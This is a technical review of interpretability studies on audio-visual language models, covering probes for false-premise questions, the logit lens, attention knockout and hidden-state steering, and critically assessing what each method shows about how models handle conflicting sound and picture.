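The product V_kᵀh measures how far the hidden state extends along each of these directions, and multiplying by V_k turns the measurements back into a vector. Subtracting that vector leaves a residual state from which the fitted regression can predict essentially nothing about the embedding. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a new probe on the residual states. They fitted the regression only on the training clips in each round, so the test questions did not affect what the projection removed.

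In the toy example from the introduction to probes, the two standard questions had the states (1, 3) and (4, 6), and the misleading ones had (3, 1) and (6, 4). Suppose the embedding is a single number that depends on the sum of the two entries. The projection then subtracts the average of each state's two entries from both entries. Both standard states become (−1, 1) and both misleading states become (1, −1), so a probe still separates them perfectly. If the embedding instead depends on the difference between the entries, the projection leaves (2, 2) and (5, 5) for both the standard and the misleading questions. A probe can no longer separate them, because the signal it used was the same as the wording signal that the projection removed.

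The vision results in IMAVB fall between these extremes. Excluding Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the residualised vision probes score between 76.7% and 80.7%, which is 3.3 to 7.3 points above the word-frequency classifier. The probe for Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni has the smallest lead.

On audio, the word-frequency classifier scores 71.4%, which is 1.9 to 6.4 points higher than the residualised scores of all seven models. Removing text information does not explain why the models score lower, because the within-modality audio probes were below 71.4% even before that step. The first version of the paper stated the audio finding more strongly. The current version acknowledges that words may account for part of the audio signal and that the evidence for a truly multimodal signal is weaker for audio than for vision. It still understates the result by saying that "several" models fall below the text classifier, when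 seven out of eight do.

The residualised vision probes' lead over text depends heavily on the choice of text baseline. In a passage on limitations, Nguyen and colleagues describe about 10 to 14 points of probe accuracy as "genuinely multimodal", which matches the probes' lead over sentence-BERT's 66.8%. The probes' lead over the stronger word-frequency baseline is less than half as large for most models.

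The projection removes what predicts sentence-BERT embeddings, but Nguyen and colleagues compare the result with a classifier that uses word frequencies. Word frequencies predict the labels much better than the embeddings do, especially on audio. A sentence embedding may blur the difference between "maroon" and "blue", while the hidden state of a large language model keeps it. OLA's residual states still have at least 3,200 dimensions in which such details could survive.

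This makes the residualised scores hard to interpret. If the projection removed all information about the wording, the right baseline would be 50%, and even the audio probes' scores of 65% to 70% would be impressive. If it removed only part, the remaining wording could explain all of the audio scores and much of the vision scores. Training a probe on the residual states to predict individual words in the premise would test this directly. If the probe could still predict that the question contains the word "blue", the removal was incomplete.

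Another option is to leave the hidden states unchanged and train two classifiers, one on word frequencies alone and one on word frequencies and hidden states together. The improvement from the first to the second would show what the hidden states add beyond the words. Hewitt and colleagues introduced this method, called conditional probing, in 2021. It would be useful for the audio questions, where a probe on the hidden states could do worse than a word-frequency classifier even if the hidden states contain some information about the sound, because they represent the words in a form that is harder for a probe to use.

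Nguyen and colleagues also use the residualised scores to compare vision with audio. In the six models other than Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, vision scores 9.2 to 14.9 points higher. They argue that wording cannot explain this gap, because the sentence-BERT classifier shows a gap of only 9.5 points between vision and audio questions. The argument fails for MiniCPM-o 2.6, whose gap is 9.2 points, and barely holds for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose gap is 10.7. The audio premises are also more abstract and so harder to check, as the researchers acknowledge. The probes suggest, but do not establish, that these models represent false claims about sound less clearly than false claims about the picture.

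### A near-perfect score at layer 2

Probes of Baichuan-Omni-1.5 tell correct questions from misleading ones almost every time, and they are most accurate at the second layer. No other model's probes come close to this accuracy at any layer. Taken at face value, the result would mean that Baichuan-Omni-1.5 compares the premise with the film almost perfectly, for both sound and picture, in its first two layers.

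A technical difference between the two kinds of input is a much more likely explanation. By layer 2, the last token has had only two rounds of attention to collect information from a prompt with thousands of tokens. That is enough to pick up something simple, such as a regular difference in format or length, but hardly enough to recognise a melody and compare it with a description. Nguyen and colleagues consider the result uninformative for comparing vision and audio, and they leave the model out of that comparison.

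Residualisation did not weaken the signal in Baichuan-Omni-1.5, where the probes still scored 99.8% and 100.0%. If that signal is an artefact, then artefacts can survive residualisation, so survival is weak evidence that a signal in the other seven models, such as OLA or Qwen2.5-Omni, comes from the film. A milder form of the same artefact could be present in those models, so it would help to know exactly what the Baichuan-Omni-1.5 probes detect.

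### Floors, ceilings and control tasks

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general method for judging probe scores. Every score gets two reference points. The floor is the best score that a classifier can reach from some simple part of the input, such as the words alone. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

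U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe at the floor, however high its raw score, and 1 for a probe at the ceiling. A negative U means the simple input alone does better than the probe.

Garg first tests the method where both reference points, the floor and the ceiling, are known exactly. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several imaginary studies, which requires inferring how much the true effects differ between studies. A probe for the combined precision of the studies explained 64% of the variance. When Garg made the individual studies noisier, this fell to 40%, although the model's representation was about as good as before. The noise had made the data less informative, which lowered the ceiling from 82% to 47%, while the floor rose from 1% to 9%. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after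 it.

He then calculated floors for well-known probes of language models. An earlier study trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat, with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's text classifier reached 92% to 98% on the same conversations. Language models had written these conversations to display the attributes, so the attributes could be identified from the words. In contrast, probes for the locations of places around the world recovered 70% to 77% of the headroom above a floor based on the spelling of the names.

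As in the study of user attributes, a language model wrote IMAVB's questions. On visual questions, the word-frequency score is 26.6 points below 100%. The residualised vision probes close between 12% (Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni) and 27% (Video-SALMONN-2) of that gap. Residualisation lowered the probes' scores by up to 4 points, and adding those points back would raise each share by at most 15 percentage points. On audio questions, the probes score below the word-frequency score for all seven models, giving negative shares from −7% to −22%.

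These shares are rough. The 100% ceiling is too high if the 50 frames a model receives miss some of the details, and a lower ceiling would raise the probes' shares. The floor is probably too low, which inflates them. Garg tries several kinds of classifier on the text and keeps the best, but warns that an even stronger one could raise the floor further. A word-frequency classifier can't detect that a description is odd, such as electronic music that recalls a 1950s jazz club. A language model given only the questions might detect this and score well above 73.4%. Nguyen and colleagues call their text scores a ceiling on what wording can predict, but those scores come from only two fairly simple classifiers.

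One of Garg's findings suggests that testing probes on a new topic is a better test. He revisited probes that had learned to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. A text classifier reaches 97% to 99% accuracy on such statements from wording alone, so a high probe score on them means little. On statements about Spanish–English translations, the same probes still scored 97%, while the text classifier dropped to 49% because the wording cues did not carry over.

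Researchers could run a similar experiment with IMAVB's existing questions by using its category labels. They could train a probe on false claims about clothing and test it on false claims about where a person stands. The probe should still work if it detects mismatches in general, but not if it relies on the word "blue". They could also have another company's model write new questions. When Garg trained text classifiers for user attributes on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which means they had relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the text.

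Control tasks address a different problem, which is that a probe may learn the task on its own instead of reading an answer the model has worked out. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the same probe on arbitrary labels, such as one of two classes assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. A probe that learns these labels well is powerful enough to memorise facts about words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, a guide to interpretability methods, lists a selectivity baseline among the checks for linear probes.

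Random labels on whole questions would be a poor control for IMAVB. Each question occurs only once, so a probe could not apply the labels it learned to the test clips and would score about 50% whatever its capacity. A more useful control would label words that recur across clips, with "blue" and "angry" in one class and "brown" and "soft" in the other, and test whether the probe can recover the class from the last token. A high score would show that the last token's state keeps individual words of the premise in a form the probe can read. Nguyen and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's concern but address it with residualisation, which does not rule this out.

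### Tests with the film withheld or exchanged

The most direct way to test whether the probes depend on the film would be to give OLA the same 2,000 questions without frames or sound, save the last token's hidden states, and train a new probe on them. This probe's accuracy would come from the model's processing of the text, including any signal that a description is implausible, so it would be a much better baseline than word frequencies. If the new probe scored 74% on visual questions, most of the original probes' lead would be due to the film. If it scored 79%, no evidence of a mismatch signal in OLA would remain.

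No one appears to have published this test for an audio-visual model, though it would require little new setup. Nguyen and colleagues already ran their models without the picture or without the sound to see how the answers changed. The step is routine for still-image models. *BTS* (2026) removes the image tokens from the prompt and runs the same network on the text alone to estimate which words it would favour without the image. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave models 960 questions about images, then repeated the questions with the image withheld, or with a grey image for models that require one. The models answered 49% to 60% correctly without the original image, against 57% to 94% with it. Both papers apply the control to models' outputs, not to probes.

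In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) study cases in which a model answers a question about an image as if it had used the image, but gives the same answer without it. They ran each question with and without the image. They labelled the response to the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer when the image was missing. They then trained probes to predict this label from hidden states recorded with the image present.

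To limit cues in the wording, the researchers paired paraphrases of the same question about the same image that had received different labels. On these pairs, a logistic regression reached 72.2% for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, where guessing scores 50%. A probe that received the difference between the two paired states reached 91.8% and 77.4%, but it needs both versions of a question, so it could not check a single question from a user. The withheld image determines the labels in this study. The probes never read states from a model without the image, so the results do not show how well a probe could do from the text alone.

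A simpler way to remove text cues is to keep the wording fixed and change the picture or film. The sentence about a blue polo shirt would be false with the original scene and true with a copy edited to recolour the shirt. Since every question would appear once with each label, a text classifier could not do better than 50%. IMAVB instead keeps the film fixed and changes the words, which makes the questions easy to produce but means that differences in wording could always explain a probe's success.

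*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides strong evidence because the correct label depends on the picture. It uses images altered to show an unfamiliar number of some object, so that the text suggests the wrong answer. When Qwen models gave the familiar number, probes at at least one middle layer assigned more than 50% probability to the number actually in the picture in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. These figures include only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples. A preference for familiar numbers cannot produce this result. The study concerns counting in still images, so it makes a similar signal in audio-visual models more plausible but does not demonstrate one.

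Researchers could also pair each IMAVB question with a randomly chosen film, which requires no editing. Nearly all the premises would then be false, including those of the standard questions. If the existing probes track a mismatch with the film, they should label almost everything misleading without further training. If they track wording or plausibility, they should still separate the two sets of questions about as well as before. The result would need careful interpretation, because a question about a man in a polo shirt conflicts with a film about penguins far more than any question in the training set conflicts with its film.

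Nguyen and colleagues propose testing how specific a probe is by altering a detail it does not target. For example, a probe for false visual details should not react when only the description of the music changes. The test would require writing and checking new questions, and the researchers maintain that none of their claims depends on the outcome. This is true of the narrow claim that a probe can separate standard from misleading questions, but the claim that hidden states encode a mismatch between the premise and the film does depend on the outcome, because a probe that reacted to any unusual wording would produce the same scores.

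## Following sound and image through the layers

The IMAVB probes read only the last token before the answer, so they cannot show how information about the film reached that token or where a model loses information it needs. To look for where this loss happens, Selvakumar and colleagues used videos with the wrong soundtrack, such as the street scene with the unseen ambulance.

The 500 samples come from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube clips, each with five human-written descriptions of its sound. Half keep their original sound. The researchers replaced the soundtracks of the other half, using a program that compared descriptions of the pictures with descriptions of the sounds and paired those with little in common. One swapped clip shows a black bird on a wire, but its soundtrack is a man talking over running water.

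The main model was the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. A second language model scored how well each caption described the sounds, from 0 to 1, by comparing it with the human descriptions. On 200 captions, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ratings of two graduate students. The average score, called fidelity, was 60% with the original sound and 23% with swapped sound.

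### Sound words at the audio tokens

A fidelity of 23% could mean that the model failed to recognise the sounds, or that it recognised them and left them out. To find out, Selvakumar and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

p(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

Here norm is the rescaling step before the output layer, and W is the output matrix. The result shows which words score highest when the output is computed directly from the hidden state h(l), skipping the remaining layers. The logit lens involves no training, so unlike a probe, it can't learn accidental cues from labelled examples.

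Selvakumar and colleagues applied the lens to every audio token and kept the top word. In the last five layers, many of these words named the source of the sound, such as "drill", "engine" or "horse", sometimes in Chinese. Words for actions, such as "drilling", appeared less consistently. A language model then scored how well the decoded words covered the sounds in the human descriptions, giving 61.4%. The swapped soundtracks make this result more convincing, because if an audio token yields the word "water" while the picture shows a bird on a wire, the word almost certainly comes from the sound.

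The lens's 61.4% and the captions' 23% measure different things. The lens score measures only recall, so wrong words don't lower it, while the caption judge also deducted points for invented sounds. In one example from the judge's instructions, a caption that correctly describes a running engine but adds the sound of wind scores 0.80, though it would score 1 on recall alone. Invented sounds are common in captions of swapped clips, because models often describe the sounds that visible objects would make. The lens also has many more chances to find the right word. A ten-second clip yields about 250 audio tokens, and so about 250 top words at each layer, while a caption contains a few dozen words at most. Scoring the decoded words against descriptions of an unrelated clip would show how much of the 61.4% comes from these extra chances.

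In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) made 50 mismatched videos by swapping the soundtracks within 25 pairs of ten-second clips, each with one sound event. They asked nine models to describe each scene and its sounds in one sentence, then checked whether the caption mentioned the event in the picture, the event in the sound, or both. Three of the models also appear in Selvakumar and colleagues' study.

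| Model | Lens score, swapped sound (%) | Caption fidelity, swapped sound (%) | Captions that mention the heard event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 61.4 | 23 | 28 of 50 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4 | 22.1 | 2 of 50 |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9 | 34.1 | 16 of 50 |

The last column comes from different and probably easier clips, so the comparison is rough, but Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentions the heard event in 56% of its captions, which is close to its lens score. Much of the gap in Selvakumar and colleagues' main result may therefore come from invented sounds and missing details rather than from a failure to mention what the model had recognised. The evidence for such a failure is much stronger in MiniCPM-o 2.6, whose captions almost never mention the sound even though its audio tokens yield most of the right words.

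### What a lens reading leaves open

The logit lens may also mislead about when the model recognises a sound. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it systematically gives some words more probability than the final layer does. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before applying the output layer. In an example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a text model completes a phrase about the best and worst of times. With the logit lens, the completion appears only at layers 9 to 11, but with the tuned lens it appears about six layers earlier. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) says it is well established that logit-lens readings are unreliable in early layers. The sound words that Selvakumar and colleagues found in the last five layers could therefore have been present earlier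 in a form that the logit lens doesn't decode.

The timing matters because, at each layer, attention lets a caption word draw only on what the audio tokens held after the previous layer. If a sound became recognisable only in the last layer, it could not affect the caption, however clearly the lens showed it there. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to interpretability methods for non-experts, warns that the model might not use what the lens or a probe finds at a layer, and that later layers can replace a word that ranks first at layer 10.

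### Blocking attention to sound or picture

Attention knockout tests whether information is used by cutting the connection that would carry it. In each attention step, a token divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to. The weights come from

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M),

where QKᵀ/√d holds a relevance score for each pair of tokens and M is a mask. A mask entry of 0 leaves a score unchanged, and an entry of −∞ makes the weight zero. Models already use −∞ to stop tokens from attending to later ones. Selvakumar and colleagues also entered −∞ wherever a caption word would attend to a video token or, in a separate test, to an audio token. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time and repeated it along the whole stack, with prompts that asked only what the model saw or only what it heard.

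On swapped clips, blocking the audio tokens in the final layers lowered the audio score by up to about 50% in relative terms. Blocking the video tokens there improved the audio score, with a relative recovery of about 50%. The researchers describe this as approaching the level for clips with their original sound. But if the score started near 23%, raising it by half would bring it only to about 35%, and closing half of the gap to 60% would bring it to about 42%. Blocking the audio tokens did not improve descriptions of the picture.

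Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the picture suppresses sound in the deep layers. The experiment shows that late attention to the picture makes descriptions of sound worse, but this could be because the picture keeps correct information about the sound out of the caption or because it adds false sounds. With the video blocked, a caption might no longer mention barking from a silent dog, and its score would rise even if it still left out an audible siren. Counting correct and invented sounds separately would distinguish the two explanations.

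A knockout also raises the weights on the connections it leaves in place. Suppose a caption word has relevance scores of 2 for a video token, 1 for an audio token and 1 for a word of the prompt. The weights are then 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Blocking the video token raises the other two to 0.50 each, so the weight on sound more than doubles. Some of the improvement could come from this extra weight.

The effect also appeared in other models. Blocking video greatly improved VideoLLaMA 2.1's descriptions of swapped sound and moderately improved MiniCPM-o 2.6's. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, it helped even on clips with the original sound.

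With the original sound in place, blocking the audio tokens lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's audio score by only about 10%. Selvakumar and colleagues infer that the model largely guesses sounds from the picture. Cascone and colleagues provide evidence for another reading. Their method, MALT, splits the logit of each caption word into parts:

logit = video + audio + prompt + earlier caption words + remainder

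The method traces the logit backwards through the layers, holding the attention weights fixed, and assigns each part to the tokens it came from through attention. When the researchers replaced the sound with silence in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the audio part of the logit for words that name a sound's source fell by 0.66 on average, but the video part rose by 0.69, so the total hardly changed. A model may therefore have used the sound even if removing it causes only a small drop.

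MALT also shows that the model draws on the right input when it mentions a sound. In mismatched videos, words for the heard event received 5.90 logit units from audio tokens and 0.00 from video tokens. Words for the event in the picture received 0.19 from audio tokens and 8.32 from video tokens. These figures are assigned by the position attended to, so a contribution counted as video may include information that the video token took from an earlier audio token.

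### Comparison with a model that cannot hear

Selvakumar and colleagues suspected that the preference for pictures comes from training. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that accepts pictures and text but no sound. Qwen2.5-Omni wrote captions describing the audio. At each step, Qwen2.5-VL received the same picture and the caption so far, and ranked all possible next tokens. Of the tokens Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds, Qwen2.5-VL ranked 66.06% first and 85.36% in its top three.

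One clip shows a helicopter, but its soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni reported a "clear and distinct" helicopter sound, using exactly the tokens that Qwen2.5-VL would have chosen. The tokens for the child speaking, which the model did detect, ranked much lower.

The 85.36% figure makes the sound's contribution look smaller than it is. It covers all 500 samples, including those with their original sound, where a model can often guess the sound from the picture, as with a barking dog. Qwen2.5-VL also received every earlier word of the caption, so once Qwen2.5-Omni had written "a dog", even a text model could predict "barking" without the picture or sound. A stricter test would use only swapped clips and only the first token that identifies each sound.

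The comparison is also weak evidence about where the preference came from, because Qwen Team built Qwen2.5-Omni on a text model. InternOmni is a better case because its developers started from InternVL, a model for pictures and text. InternVL ranked 70.62% of the sound tokens first and only 10.07% outside its top three. This is consistent with an inherited preference, but the two limitations above apply here too.

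### The route to a multiple-choice answer

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied the same 3-billion-parameter model in *From Senses to Decisions* and came to a different view of the late layers. They tested the model on AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-option questions about people speaking in videos, such as what a man in a blue shirt says just before he puts on a red jacket.

Attention to the video rises sharply at layer 31 of the model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0. Most of that attention goes to a few video tokens, generally the first of a frame, whose hidden states contain some extremely large numbers. Such tokens, known as attention sinks, attract attention whether or not they hold anything useful, so the rise does not by itself show that the picture dominates in the late layers. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked all text tokens from attending to video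 and audio from layer 31 onwards, accuracy went from 42.24% to 42.52%. Selvakumar and colleagues' lens readings produced sound words in these same last five layers.

Further knockouts showed that information from the picture and sound passes to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the last token in later layers. Blocking the last token from attending directly to the video or audio had little effect. When the researchers deleted all video and audio tokens after layer 26, and the question's words apart from the answer options after layer 29, accuracy on four of the benchmark's tasks changed by at most one percentage point. They found the same route in a larger version of Qwen2.5-Omni and in two sizes of video-SALMONN 2 Plus.

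Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the late integration in Selvakumar and colleagues' captions may result from attention sinks. This is a good objection to the evidence from attention weights, which also rose for video in the deeper layers, but it is less convincing against the knockouts, because blocking late attention changed the captions. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the difference in results. A specific question identifies which details the model needs, and the question's tokens can hold them. Because a request to describe a scene doesn't identify those details in advance, the model may have to use the picture and sound again for each new caption word. Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge that captioning may use other routes.

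IMAVB also uses multiple-choice questions, so the route through the question tokens is more relevant here. That route would also fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the probes are most accurate near the middle layers in most of the models. But Suharitdamrong and colleagues ran their knockouts only on questions that the model answered correctly, so the results show how information travels when the model succeeds. An answer that accepts a false premise may arise in another way.

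Other studies of conflict rely on attention weights alone. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that models shifted their attention more strongly between picture and sound when the two did not match, especially in deeper layers. The paper interprets this as a sign that the deeper layers select which input the model relies on. Given the result on sinks, a large change in attention may have no effect on the answer, so this interpretation needs support from a knockout experiment.

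### Tokens that hold both sound and picture

Attention sinks sometimes hold information. In *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied which video tokens store information from the sound and which audio tokens store information from the picture. They used short clips with 20 answer options and selected those in which the sound decided the answer, meaning that the model gave the same answer with sound alone as with both inputs, but a different answer with the picture alone.

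Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run uses the intact clip. The second omits the sound, and the model answers incorrectly. The third also omits the sound, but the researchers copy the hidden states of some video tokens from the first run into it. If this makes the original answer more likely, those video tokens must have held information from the sound.

For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, copying all 1,440 video tokens raised the probability of the original answer by 7.83 percentage points. Copying only about 600 sink tokens raised it by 6.99 points, compared with 4.05 for the same number of random tokens. Jung and colleagues then split the sink tokens into two halves and found that the half receiving relatively more attention from audio tokens, which they call cross-modal sinks, raised it by 6.57 points, compared with 0.89 for the other half. The pattern was similar but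 weaker for picture information in audio tokens, with almost no effect in one of the five models.

This does not necessarily contradict Suharitdamrong and colleagues, because the two studies use the word "sink" differently. Jung and colleagues' widest definition covers about 40% of video tokens, chosen by how often they act as sinks across all layers. The sinks at layer 31 are a few tokens that appear late. Video tokens could store information from the sound in earlier layers and pass it on before attention to them loses its effect.

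Jung and colleagues also found that when a model names an absent animal in a caption, it attends more to sinks that hold only one kind of input than when it generates a correct word. In one example, a model recognises zebras in the picture but mistakes their braying for a dog, and writes that a dog is barking in the background. Shifting attention towards the cross-modal sinks reduced the share of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's animal captions with an invented object from 48.2% to 36.9%, but made the captions slightly less complete. The improvement makes it more plausible that these tokens affect the output, but it concerns invented objects, not the detection of a conflict.

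### Conflict and commitment in VideoLLaMA 2

The ICML 2026 paper *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* makes the strongest claim about the failure, which it places in the later layers. It argues that VideoLLaMA 2 detects a conflict between sound and picture early, then overwrites that result with a preferred answer. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Sudheer, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in more detail and interprets them more cautiously.

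The evidence for early detection comes from switching off attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention step. On 100 yes-or-no questions about mismatched clips, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and counted wrong answers. For 21 heads, clustered in layers 15 to 18, this raised the error rate by at least one percentage point, or one extra error. It never lowered the error rate by as much for any head. Chance would probably have produced some decreases of that size too, so the cluster may be real, but its function is unclear. The correct answer was "No" for 92% of the conflict questions from which the 100 came, and any response other than an exact "Yes" or "No" counted as an error. A head could therefore be among the 21 because it favours "No" or keeps the model to the required format.

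The evidence for late commitment comes from the logit lens. Sudheer and colleagues found that the top word stops changing at about layer 25.5 of 28, but they ran this analysis only on conflicting clips. Text models also settle on their final word late, and lens readings from middle layers are unreliable, so late commitment on these clips is not evidence that the model overwrote a conflict. A comparison with matching clips would show whether conflict changes the timing. The researchers call the link between the heads and the late commitment correlational.

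Their training experiments are more informative. Three ways of aligning sound and picture more closely moved the share of "Yes" answers on the full AVHBench from 56% to 35%, but accuracy stayed between 49.0% and 50.2%. Like several of the prompts in IMAVB, the training changed the model's default answer without changing its ability to tell the cases apart.

### When the preferred input becomes readable

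In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which input a model will follow. They combined a text, an image and a sound that each supported a different answer option. Eight of ten models chose the image's answer more than half the time, and all ten chose the sound's answer less than 21% of the time.

In the first 30% of the layers, the probes' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. It rose steeply between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers, peaked at about 90% for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, and fell in the last 20% of the layers. The choice between inputs therefore becomes readable at roughly the depth where Suharitdamrong and colleagues found picture and sound information passing into the question.

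These probes measure something different from IMAVB's because their labels come from the model's own choice. A high score shows that the choice is forming, but not whether the model has detected a conflict. Used as error detectors on AVHBench, the probes separated false reports of a sound or object from correct answers with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.89. But Yan and colleagues tested only questions whose correct answer was "No", so every error was a "Yes". A probe that merely anticipated the model's answer would therefore also do well.

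Models also don't always favor pictures over sound. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) tested a model on clips where the face and voice showed different emotions, and found that its middle layers attended far more to the sound. When the researchers gave the model equal numbers of audio and video tokens, it did better on clips where the picture showed the true emotion. Which input the model favors can therefore depend on how many tokens each one has.

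### Where the studies place the loss

| Study | Task | Method | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selvakumar and colleagues | Captions with swapped sound | Attention knockout | Picture interferes with sound in the final layers |
| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Multiple choice, correct answers only | Attention knockout | Inputs pass to the question in middle layers, then to the last token |
| Sudheer and colleagues | Yes or no, mismatched clips | Head removal, logit lens | Possible conflict heads at layers 15–18, settled answer near 25.5 of 28 |
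| Yan and colleagues | Choice between three conflicting inputs | Probes | Choice becomes readable at 40–70% of depth |

Only the first and third of these studies claim to show where information is lost. The first has considerably stronger evidence, because blocking attention to the picture in the late layers changed the captions, but this evidence applies to descriptions of sound. For multiple-choice questions, the best evidence suggests that a model would have to compare a premise with the film in its middle layers, but nobody has traced a failed comparison there.

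All four studies give the model conflicting inputs or ask ordinary questions, and none uses a question with a false premise. Researchers could study such questions by applying attention knockout to IMAVB's existing items. They could block the question's tokens from attending to the film, a few layers at a time, and measure how well the probes still separate misleading from standard questions. A sharp drop in probe accuracy when certain layers are blocked would show where the model compares the words "blue polo shirt" with the maroon shirt in the picture.

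## Whether changing hidden states or scores changes the answer

Even if researchers found the layer where a model compares the words "blue polo shirt" with the maroon shirt in the picture, that comparison might never affect the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises this problem for probes in general.

For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, x and y, where x is 1 for misleading questions and 0 for standard ones. The remaining layers compute the margin between the rejection option and the best other answer as 0·x + 2·y. A probe that reads x classifies every question correctly, but changing x from 0 to 1 doesn't change the margin. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and many layers may follow, so researchers have to change the state and check whether the answer changes.

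Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing hidden states with changing them in a small vision model that counts black shapes. The model has 12 layers and computes the count from a single summary token. They ran it on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed, then copied hidden states from one run into the other.

By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with more than 90% accuracy, but copying that token's state changed the model's count only in the final layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total from the object tokens, yet copying one object's state from the two-object run raised the model's count from 1 to 2.

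The summary token is a fairly close parallel to the last token, which the IMAVB probes read. Huang and Chang suggest that a copied state had little effect because attention was still adding new information to the summary token in the middle layers. A probe that detects false premises at layer 14 of OLA could likewise be reading information that doesn't affect which letter OLA chooses.

### Shifting the answer and shifting disagreement

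Cho and Park ran this kind of test on Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5. They used matched image and audio items from *XModBench* (2025), a benchmark for consistency across types of input, with 1,350 items from one group of tasks and 465 from another. The models answered the image and audio versions differently on 23% to 70% of the items, depending on the model and task group.

The researchers first looked for the part of the hidden state that encodes the model's answer. They trained a probe on the last token's hidden state to predict which letter, A to D, the model would choose. The probe computes a score for each letter from a separate list of weights. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only three independent directions matter, and these form the answer subspace. At the final layer, a state's three coordinates in this subspace identified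 the model's letter in 94% to nearly 100% of cases.

They then removed the answer subspace from each state with the same kind of projection as in residualisation. A second probe used what remained of the audio and image states, along with the difference between them, to predict whether the model's two answers would differ. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 66% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Cho and Park kept the two most important directions from the probe's weights and called them the disagreement subspace.

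Finally, they shifted the last token's state about three quarters of the way through the layers:

h′ = h + αBδ

B holds the directions of the chosen subspace, δ sets the direction of the shift within it, and α sets the size of the shift. In the answer subspace, the shift pointed from the states for the current letter towards those for the next letter. In the disagreement subspace, it pointed from items with matching answers towards items with different answers. A random pair of directions served as a control. The table shows the share of predictions that changed, as a range over the six combinations of model and task group.

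| Shift size α | Answer subspace (%) | Disagreement subspace (%) | Random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0–11.0 | 0–1.0 | 0–0.5 |
| 5 | 7.5–27.5 | 0–1.0 | 0–1.0 |
| 10 | 17.0–81.0 | 0–2.0 | 0–1.5 |
| 20 | 48.5–99.5 | 0–3.0 | 0.5–4.5 |
| 40 | 82.5–100 | 0–5.0 | 0.5–9.0 |

The largest shifts in the answer subspace changed most predictions, while shifts in the disagreement subspace changed no more predictions than random shifts did. But the largest answer shift changed at most 3 out of 100 predictions when the researchers applied it in an earlier layer, where a probe could not yet read the answer well.

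The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. One unit of α is one standard deviation of the states' coordinates in the relevant subspace, and the states vary much more in the answer subspace. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the larger task group, the standard deviation is 7.24 in the answer subspace and 0.84 in the disagreement subspace, so an answer shift is almost nine times as long as a disagreement shift with the same α. A disagreement shift with α = 40 is about as long as an answer shift with α = 4.6. The answer shift still changed more of this model's predictions at a similar length (9.0% at α = 5, against 1.5% for the disagreement shift at α = 40), but the difference is much smaller than in the table's bottom row.

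Part of the result also follows from the method itself. Cho and Park removed the answer subspace first, so the disagreement subspace could not include any direction from it, even one that predicted disagreement. This probably excluded little in Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5, where the answer subspace predicted disagreement no better than chance, but in Gemma-4-E4B the answer subspace reached 59% and 65%.

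A shift that doesn't change the answer is informative only if it reached its target. For 40 items in Qwen2.5-Omni, Cho and Park confirmed that the disagreement probe classified every shifted state as a case of disagreement, but none of the model's predictions changed. By the later layers, the shift had shrunk from 40 standard deviations to about 4. The later layers might have corrected it, or they might shrink any unusual change to a state.

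Deleting a subspace was a much less sensitive test than shifting it. Deletion changed at most 9 of 240 predictions, even when Cho and Park deleted the answer subspace. If a model's answers stayed the same after a mismatch signal was deleted, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.

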